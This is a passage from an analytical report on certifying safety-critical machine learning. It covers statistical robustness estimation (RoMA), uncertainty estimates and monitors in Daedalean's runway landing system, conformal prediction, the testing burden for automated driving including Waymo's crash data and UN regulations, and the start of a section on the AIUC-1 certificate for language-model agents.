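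The method, RoMA, starts from one input that the network classifies correctly:

1. Create many randomly disturbed copies within the chosen distance.
2. Record the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and if not, try to transform them so that they do.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's confidence would cross a set threshold.

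An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Assuming a bell curve makes the method powerful but risky. Suppose 1,000 disturbed pictures give wrong-answer scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the curve predicts about one failure in a billion. Without the curve, 1,000 samples and no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The much lower estimate depends on the curve holding far beyond any score the tester observed, which a normality test on 1,000 scores cannot check.

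Levy and Perl cite earlier experiments that compared RoMA's estimates with exact counts. On ACAS Xu networks, the estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test, but the estimates were still close, at 94.44 per cent against a true value of 94.61 and 93.94 per cent against 93.84.

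This is good evidence that RoMA can measure fairly common failures, but very little evidence that it can measure rare ones. If the error on ACAS Xu was close to one percentage point, it was about ten million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Levy and Perl want to certify.

Sampling can also estimate how often a limit is broken, which a proof does not show. In the one-neuron example, a limit of 4.3 on y does not always hold, and a verification tool would show this. But only about 0.7 per cent of the region breaks the limit, so 100 random samples would miss it about half the time. For sensor noise, an engineer often needs to know the rate, since a rare small error in a bearing's estimated life may be tolerable. The rate is nearly irrelevant against an attacker who can look for the worst input, and Levy and Perl exclude attacks from the method's scope. For the 17 bearing properties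 that verification refuted, adding sampling could have shown how much of each region fails.

### What a regulator would have to fix

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure rate, and the range of disturbances over which it applies, before any test. Neither follows from engineering alone, and fixing them publicly in advance would specify what Article 15 leaves open by using the word "appropriate".

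The authority would also have to specify how likely each disturbance within the range is, set the confidence level and define what counts as a failure. Because gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network already classifies correctly, the authority would need a separate limit on errors on undisturbed inputs.

Levy and Perl's remedy for scores that fail the normality test undermines this plan. They suggest narrowing or redefining the range of disturbances until the scores pass, and marking the rest as uncertified. The tester would then be choosing which conditions the certificate covers after seeing the results, according to where the scores are normally distributed. If the excluded conditions are common in use, the authority should refuse the certificate.

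Their case study, an automatic emergency brake, does not test the method at its limits. They set a failure rate of one in a billion per operating hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, but report no measured failure rate. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are needed. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 quintillion, or about 73,000 years of sampling at a million samples a second.

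## Camera-based landing guidance: evidence about uncertainty

Proofs and sampling tests check a network before anyone relies on it. A network can also estimate the uncertainty of each output as it runs, so that a pilot or another system can disregard doubtful outputs. These estimates can be wrong, so a certifier needs evidence for them too. Some of the most detailed published evidence concerns a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses a camera to guide small aircraft to a runway.

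### From camera picture to landing guidance

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe the system after a year's joint work with the FAA. A forward-facing camera takes six pictures a second, which go through five steps:

1. A neural network draws a box around each runway it finds, and conventional software follows the boxes from picture to picture.
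2. Once the pilot has selected a runway, the software enlarges its box to three times the size and shrinks the contents to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. Four networks each estimate six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet, and how uncertain those numbers are. The software combines their answers.
4. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away.
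5. A Kalman filter predicts the aircraft's position from its recent motion and blends the prediction with the new measurement. The more uncertain the measurement, the less weight it gets.

The last step uses the uncertainty estimate in the guidance. If the estimate is too low, the filter follows bad measurements, and if it is too high, the filter relies on its own prediction even when the aircraft has drifted away from it.

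The system is meant for daylight, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, and for distances of about 3.7 to 0.6 kilometres from the runway. The researchers assigned landing guidance to assurance level C when it advises a pilot and to level A when it steers an aircraft with no pilot. EASA's current limits would rule out the use without a pilot.

### From joint studies to a defence company

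Daedalean developed its case for certification with the regulators. The first study, published by EASA in 2020, introduced the W-shaped process and used the landing system as its example. The second study ended in May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes that work, which used a system that spots other aircraft and examined monitors and uncertainty more closely. The FAA project applied the process to the landing system and tested the system in flight. EASA also uses the landing system as a worked example in its guidance.

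Alcock reports in *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* that Destinus, a European maker of drones and missiles, agreed in August 2025 to buy Daedalean. Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs. It promises to keep working on civil aviation, including pilot assistance, but most of the uses it lists are military, and Daedalean's former chief executive now oversees its military programmes. Destinus calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in the announcement without naming a certificate or a product, and EASA names no approved product in its 2026 account of its AI work either.

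### Flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the team made two flights from Melbourne, Florida, in a small Cessna with FAA staff on board, and flew eighteen test approaches in all.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Clear day, 4 approaches | Guidance on all, with brief losses in two that included sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | Clear day, 4 approaches | Guidance on two, none on two |
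| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | Low sun and glare, 3 approaches | Guidance on all |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Fading light, 7 approaches | Guidance began 2.6 km away at first, later at shorter distances |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | One landing by day, one in near-darkness | Guidance by day only |

At Vero Beach 12L, the system twice failed to lock onto the correct runway because a parallel one came into view first. Its uncertainty was very high, so it correctly gave no guidance. Between airports, however, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release on AVweb, reports that the system spotted a runway it had not seen before from almost 5 kilometres, but omits that it gave no guidance on two of the seven approaches to such runways.

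The tests could measure accuracy only roughly, because the GPS reference had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. On the first approach, the system mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. That angle corresponds to about 24 metres of height where guidance began and 8 metres where it was due to end, so near the runway the GPS uncertainty was at least as large as the error being measured.

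On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. The networks' uncertainty estimates cannot reflect such an error, because the system uses the width after the networks have run.

The system gave some of its most impressive guidance around and after sunset, outside its limits, although the FAA pilots also reported that in the evening it missed a runway they could see. Daedalean had switched off its unfinished monitor for unfamiliar inputs. A working monitor should have withheld guidance on at least some of those approaches, so the flights give little evidence about how the complete system would behave.

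### Three questions about an uncertainty estimate

Suppose a landing system gives its height with a range of 30 feet either way, and its maker claims that the range contains the true height 90 per cent of the time. The system is *well calibrated* if that claim holds on average. A certifier can measure this by counting how many ranges contain the true height, which should be 900 out of 1,000 in this case.

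But 800 of those pictures might show runways in good light and 200 might show runways in glare. If the range contains the true height in 784 of the 800 and 116 of the 200, the total is still 900, but in glare the range is right only 58 per cent of the time. Good calibration therefore does not show that the range is right for a particular output. Nobody can check that from a single picture, because one error falls either inside the range or outside it. A certifier can count how often the range contains the true height for each runway, distance and kind of light, and check whether the system gives wider ranges where its errors are larger.

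Neither count applies to the river and its bridges, because there is no runway position to get right or wrong. A certifier can instead measure how often a monitor rejects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those of a kind the system was not built for, and how often it rejects good ones.

### How well Daedalean's estimates matched its errors

Daedalean's networks give a standard deviation for each of the six numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by its stated standard deviation. If the estimates are right, the results should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

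On validation pictures, the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations had standard deviations of 0.51 to 0.73, so the networks overestimated their errors. At 0.51, about 95 per cent of normally distributed errors fall within one predicted standard deviation, instead of the expected 68. Overestimating the errors makes the filter slow to use good measurements. Part of the overestimate came from disagreement among the four networks. The researchers had expected too little disagreement, because the networks share a design and training data. They suggested that the models might be unstable.

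A more serious weakness is that the researchers left one runway out of these figures because its errors were biased, probably for lack of training data, and would have shifted the glide slope up or down. A certifier should first ask for the results from that runway and check whether the networks produced larger uncertainty estimates there, as they should have. If they didn't, the ranges were wrong on the runway where a pilot most needed a warning, however good the average was elsewhere.

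The team also had no separate test set, because the system was still being designed. To illustrate a performance guarantee, they assumed that a million test pictures would give the same figures as the validation pictures. They estimated that collecting that many pictures would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

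Cima and colleagues say that performance guarantees require inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. Daedalean's design has two monitors to check this. One is conventional software that takes the aircraft's rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation. It compares that position with the operating limits and the runway database to determine whether a runway could be in view. It also rejects pictures whose brightness, contrast or sharpness is out of range. It could therefore reject a dark picture or a picture of a river between airports, but not a well-lit picture of a road close to a real runway.

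The other monitor scales the networks' combined uncertainty by the average from training, turns it into a single score and rejects any picture whose score exceeds a threshold. The four networks started from different random weights, so they should give similar answers where the training data determined the answer and different ones elsewhere. But they were trained on the same pictures, so they may also give the same wrong answer.

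Balduzzi and colleagues tested this monitor on validation pictures and on false runways that the detector had boxed during flights. They expressed the threshold as a multiple of the score that 99 per cent of training pictures stayed below:

| Threshold | Good pictures accepted | Accepted pictures that show a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

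The researchers call these columns recall and precision and treat a rejected picture as the positive result. But the figures make sense only if an accepted picture is the positive result, because loosening the threshold cannot make the monitor catch more false runways.

At the chosen threshold, the monitor rejects 3.6 per cent of good pictures, or about 19 in a 90-second approach. Scattered rejections do little harm because the filter can bridge the gaps. But the researchers' examples of wrongly rejected pictures all show runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. False alarms would therefore tend to cluster and could interrupt guidance for several seconds. Missed detections, in which the monitor accepts a bad picture, are more dangerous because the system could then guide the aircraft towards something that is not a runway.

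The monitor therefore needs evidence of its own, and these figures are not enough. The 98.6 per cent depends on how many false runways the test contained. With ten times as many, the same monitor would have scored about 88 per cent. The researchers also appear to have chosen the threshold using the same pictures on which they reported the monitor's performance. A certifier would want fresh pictures and more kinds of unfamiliar input, such as a dirty lens or a snow-covered runway, because even a perfect result on false runways would be little evidence about the other kinds.

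Later designs also check whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more signals than it needs can check whether they agree on one position. In the landing system, the network locates several points on the runway, and the software can check whether they fit a single aircraft position. This can expose one misplaced corner, but it would probably not detect that the network had mistaken a parallel runway for the intended one, because the parallel runway's corners would also fit a single position.

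*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes other consistency checks, which test the position and shape of boxes and look for objects that appear inconsistently over time. It notes that such checks tend to be specific to one application and require expert knowledge. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the system. The study's approach conditions include descent angles of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, so Daedalean's 8-degree approach at Melbourne would be outside them.

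### Conformal prediction

Nothing guarantees that the uncertainty a network states is right, even on average. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by using the network's past errors to set the range. It needs n calibration examples that played no part in training:

1. Choose α, the acceptable share of ranges that miss the truth, such as 0.1.
2. Run the network on the n examples and record the size of each error.
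3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin. The brackets mean "round up".
5. Add the margin on both sides of each new output.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, each new range extends 12 pixels in each direction.

The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest, so the range contains the truth at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds for any network and, unlike RoMA, does not require the errors to follow a bell curve.

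The 90 per cent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage for one set will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. With 9,999, it will usually be within about 0.6 points of 90. A certifier who approves one calibrated system should therefore ask how many examples were used to calibrate it.

Very small values of α also require many examples. If n is below 1/α − 1, the formula points to a position beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite margin. A failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples.

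### Margins around a runway

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two YOLO detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They wanted each box to contain the whole runway because the next stage locates the runway's corners inside the box, and the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners.

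Average precision, the usual score for detectors, can count a box as correct even when it cuts off part of the runway. The detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 per cent on the test pictures by this measure. When the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3 per cent.

They set α to 0.3, for a target of 70 per cent. Each of a box's four sides needs its own margin, so they used the Bonferroni correction and allowed each side a failure rate of 0.075. The margins were either a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of the box's size.

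| Detector | Margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | Average precision with containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 52.7% |

All four exceeded the target, which the researchers attribute to the cautious correction. If the errors on the four sides were independent, about 73 per cent of boxes would contain the runway (0.925⁴). The share would be higher if errors tended to occur together in the same box.

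The experiment shows that the method can achieve a promised average, but 70 per cent is far too low for landing an aircraft. Even the best version cut off part of the runway in 23 per cent of boxes. With a camera like Daedalean's, that would be more than one such box a second. The researchers note that users can choose a smaller α, though this makes the boxes larger.

The guarantee also applies only to boxes that the researchers could pair with a real runway, so it does not cover a missed runway or a box drawn around a river. Each picture in the dataset has one labelled runway, so the tests do not cover the parallel runways at Vero Beach. All the training pictures were synthetic. The test set mixed synthetic and real pictures, and the coverage figures pool the two. A system calibrated on such a mixture would have no guarantee in real flight, because every picture there is real.

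### Rare conditions and successive pictures

The guarantee holds only on average, so if pictures with severe glare are rare, the range can be wrong in all of them even when exchangeability holds. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition, but this requires separate examples for every combination of glare, distance and weather.

Zouzou and colleagues suggest applying conformal prediction to the outputs of an ensemble or another model that estimates uncertainty. One way is to divide each calibration error by its estimated uncertainty, take the 90th smallest ratio and multiply it by the uncertainty of each new output. This gives a wider range where the estimated uncertainty is higher, but the guarantee still holds only on average. They also cite methods that preserve the guarantee under limited changes to the input by using networks whose output cannot change too quickly.

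Successive pictures of one approach are also not independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the networks' errors stayed correlated for about 3 seconds, or 18 pictures. A 90-second approach with 540 pictures therefore provides only as much information about the average error as 30 independent pictures. The million test pictures they assumed would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones, and the margin on the average error would grow from 0.03 to 0.12 stated standard deviations.

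The effect on safety calculations can be much larger. In one of their examples, the detector misses the runway in 10 per cent of pictures, and the tracker loses the runway after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of losing the runway within five minutes is about 1 in 6 million. If they came in blocks of 18 pictures, the tracker would almost certainly lose it. Real misses probably fall between these extremes, so a certifier needs to see how long runs of misses last. The researchers propose investigating what causes the correlation, including it in the analysis, and using filters designed for correlated errors.

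A certifier could require conformal prediction to use the largest error in each approach as that approach's only score. With 99 calibration approaches, the margin would hold throughout at least 90 per cent of new approaches, as long as the new ones are exchangeable with the old. It would be wider than a margin that covers only single pictures.

However, 99 approaches to the same runway give little evidence about a different one. To cover new airports, the certifier would need one score per airport. Daedalean collected its pictures at 14 airports, and with n = 14 and α = 0.1 the formula selects the 14th smallest score, which is the worst. The margin would depend on that one airport, and using all 14 airports for scores would have left Daedalean none for training.

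## Automated driving: failure rates too low to test

The lower the failure rate an applicant claims, the more test cases any statistical method needs. This is a particular problem for automated driving because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, puts US road deaths at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless car ten times as deadly would still average about 9 million miles between deaths.

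### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Turned round, the rule gives the amount of clean testing that a claim requires:

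| Claimed failure rate | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

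The last row is a traditional aviation target for the most critical functions. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, so the aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing against such targets could take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running, the average wait would be 114 years.

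They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The second is redundancy. If two programs each fail on one input in 30,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on about one in 900 million. Testers can feasibly test each program separately, but they can confirm independence only by observing joint failures, which are again too rare to test for. The programs might share a weakness; for example, a driving network and a separate emergency brake might both overlook a person lying in the road.

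Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating this reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it.

### A formula for one manoeuvre

Regulators could still test particular manoeuvres. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself while a person stays ready to take over. The regulation originally applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

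The regulation contains a numerical rule for another vehicle that cuts in ahead. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A car that hits a vehicle cutting in 13 metres ahead has failed, provided that the other driver's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand.

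Anyone with a test track can check this, but the test covers only one manoeuvre under good conditions and cannot measure how often the car will mistake a lorry for a bridge. Regulation 157 therefore also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis and processes.

In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. An applicant submits a formal description of the system, its limits and its safety concept, but may keep confidential analyses on its own premises for assessors to inspect. A technical service tests the car on a track and on the road. The announcements of Drive Pilot's approval gave the operating conditions but no failure rate or test results, so outsiders could not tell whether the system had passed comfortably or only just.

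### The new UN rules

A car that drives anywhere in a city faces far too many situations for a list of formulas to cover. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved new rules for automated driving systems in general (UN News, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

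Neither text automatically applies everywhere. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it is not yet in force in December 2026. Under the global regulation, each country decides how much to adopt, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

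Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes what makers must provide:

- a safety management system covering development, production and use, with internal and external audits
- a description of the operational design domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and light
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
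- a *safety case*, meaning a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- monitoring after sale, with reports to the authorities on events that affect safety

The performance requirements are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Sidley finds no quantitative thresholds. The European Union had already moved in this direction. Its regulation for fully automated vehicles cites the complexity of such systems as the reason makers' documentation must supplement the tests.

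The new rules expect a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 used the same phrase and, as guidance, gave a numerical model of such a driver that included a 0.75-second delay before braking. For the new rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that each maker explain how it determines and applies this standard, and that no approach be presumed better than another. Under this proposal, one maker could simulate an alert driver in thousands of conflicts while another compared its system's crash rate with the general population's, and the two results would not be comparable.

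Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical driver is not a sufficient standard without objective criteria. It also called for independent assessment, warning that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where no authority approves vehicles before sale.

The regulators had good reason not to make makers show a death rate before approval, since none could have done so, but this does not justify leaving out every numerical requirement. Human drivers cause reported injuries about 70 times as often as deaths, so a few million miles can provide useful evidence about injuries. The rules could have set a maximum rate of injury crashes for the first months of service and required the maker to withdraw any system that exceeded it.

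### What 271 million driverless miles show

Service records are now long enough to apply such a limit. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few for a conclusion about injuries. By June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

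| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's approximate total | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

(The totals in the last two columns follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.)

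Chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exact, but 85 per cent would still be a large improvement. The company stands to gain from the result, but it uses crash reports that NHTSA requires, publishes its data for others to check, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

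The human benchmark is the part of the comparison most open to dispute. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction comes from national estimates, but reporting may differ between cities.

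The unit of counting matters even more. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, which is the right unit for comparing human drivers with its own fleet. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi matches a competent and careful driver. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If the same share of serious crashes involved alcohol, removing them all from the benchmark would still leave about 34, compared with Waymo's 3. Vehicle age explains little of the difference. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, injury claims for Waymo's vehicles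 were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent models.

Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it and now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the totals do not show how many rear-end crashes resulted from the way its cars brake.

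There is therefore strong evidence that this service injures fewer people per mile than the average driver on surface streets in these areas. The evidence does not cover motorways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, or snow, which is rare in these cities. It also applies to the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in difficult situations. Consumer Reports wants companies to report when they use such help, and their miles driven as well as their crashes.

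Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and is based on a national death rate that includes rural roads and motorways.

### After a software update

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors would want a separate test of the current version.

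Suppose Waymo releases a new version and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or three and a half weeks of driving, would show that the new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Evidence about injuries in general would be available within days, but evidence about deaths would take at least 16 months. Waymo would probably release another update before then, so a single version might never have a statistically adequate record on deaths.

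These miles also accumulate on public roads after the release. If the update had made the cars worse than human drivers, people would be hurt while the evidence was being collected. Waymo says its crash comparisons do not establish whether a system is "safe enough", and that it decides this before each release through its own safety framework and safety case. The decision to release an update therefore has to rest on a combination of weaker evidence.

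### A cautious prior belief

Bayesian inference is one way to combine evidence. It starts from a prior belief about the failure rate, based on evidence such as good engineering or an earlier version's record, and updates that belief with test results. But experts can rarely justify a complete prior, which would assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Conservative* Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements from them and uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

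Let p be the human death rate per mile, and suppose the experts are confident to degree θ that the car's rate is no higher than ε, a tenth of p. The least favourable prior puts all of this confidence at ε itself and all the remaining doubt just above p, where a dangerous car is most likely to survive the test. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is at least

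θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The term e^(−εn) is the chance that a car with death rate ε drives n miles without a death, and e^(−pn) is the same for a car at the human rate. The number of clean miles needed to reach 95 per cent confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

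With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the method needs more miles than the rule of three. It reduces testing only for experts who are already fairly confident, and those who start at 95 per cent need no test driving. The experts must also believe that the failure rate is lower than the target. If ε equals p, the two exponential terms are the same and the confidence stays at θ, however many miles are driven without failure.

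The weakest assumption is therefore θ. After an update, the natural source for θ is the previous version's record, but using that record assumes that the update made nothing much worse, which is what the assessor wants to find out. The assessor could check this assumption against how often the developer's past updates increased the rate of injury crashes, for which there is enough data.

### Simulated miles

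Simulation can accumulate test miles much faster than driving, and it can repeat a dangerous situation without hurting anyone. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each simulation with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

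This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes human drivers make. But a collection of human crashes includes none that only a machine would cause, such as a crash caused by braking to a stop for a plastic bag on a fast road, so the results cannot give an overall death rate, however accurate the reconstruction.

The UN rules require makers to show that their simulations are credible. A maker can do this by driving a manoeuvre on a track, repeating it in simulation, and comparing the braking distances and the objects that the sensors detected. The weakest assumption is that a simulator that passes these checks in common situations is also accurate in rare ones, for which there are almost no real recordings. Results in simulated fog match those in real fog poorly, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

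The simulator also needs the right mix of situations. If pedestrians step out from behind parked vans a tenth as often in the simulator as on real roads, the estimated crash rate will be wrong even after a billion simulated miles. Simulating more miles would narrow the margin of error without correcting the mistake. Developers can measure how often common situations occur from their fleets' recordings, but they have to guess the frequency of situations the fleets have never encountered.

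### Safety cases

A safety case can bring all this evidence together. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that the car is free from unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. That claim would rest on further claims that the developer has identified the hazards, that the car handles each one, and that the company will notice and correct problems in service. Test results, simulations and audits would support these claims. The FAA's researchers proposed arguments of the same general form for aircraft.

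Its weakest assumption is that the list of hazards and the reasoning are complete. Even a small doubt about this can outweigh a very low calculated risk. Suppose a safety case concludes that the car will cause one death in a billion miles, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument has missed something and the true rate is one in a million. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 1 in a billion + 0.01 × 1 in a million ≈ 11 in a billion

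which is 11 times the calculated risk and about the same as the human death rate. Improving the calculated figure to one in ten billion would hardly change this. The developer would do better to reduce the 1 per cent, for example by paying an independent team to look for missing hazards.

Before releasing an update, a maker can also commit to a result that would show its safety case is wrong. At Waymo's present rate, 5 million miles should produce three or four injury crashes. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one of every 400 stretches of that length, so a company that saw ten after an update would have good reason to return to the previous version while it investigated.

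## Language-model agents: certifying reliability when outputs vary

Crash statistics are useful for robotaxis because people can usually agree on whether a car has hit something, but agreeing on whether a language-model agent has failed is much harder. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, database or payment system so it can take a series of actions as well as write text.

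Suppose an airline's agent answers customers' messages, changes bookings and issues refunds. Customers can write anything, so the airline cannot map out the possible inputs as Collins could for its altitude adviser. Many replies to one message would be acceptable, and the CertAInty researchers conceded that this is partly why language models need new requirements and methods. The agent may also grant a refund today and refuse it tomorrow in response to an identical message. And the airline probably rents the model from a supplier that can replace it.

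### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a private standard and certificate for such agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the release of 15 July 2026. The standard has four requirements on reliability:

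| Requirement | Evidence | Who checks | How often | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D001: prevent hallucinations | Checks of answers against sources, citations, uncertainty labels | Accredited auditor | Yearly | None stated |
| D002: test for hallucinations | Test report | AIUC | At least every 3 months | None stated |
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Settings that limit the tools, caps on transactions, records of calls | Accredited auditor | Yearly | None stated |
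| D004: test tool calls | Test report | AIUC | At least every 3 months | None stated |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Prediction Guard, which sells software to catch hallucinations, quotes the evidence for D001 as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". Groundedness validation compares an answer with trusted documents before the customer sees it. An auditor can confirm from the code that this check exists, but needs the tests under D002 to find out how many false statements get past it.

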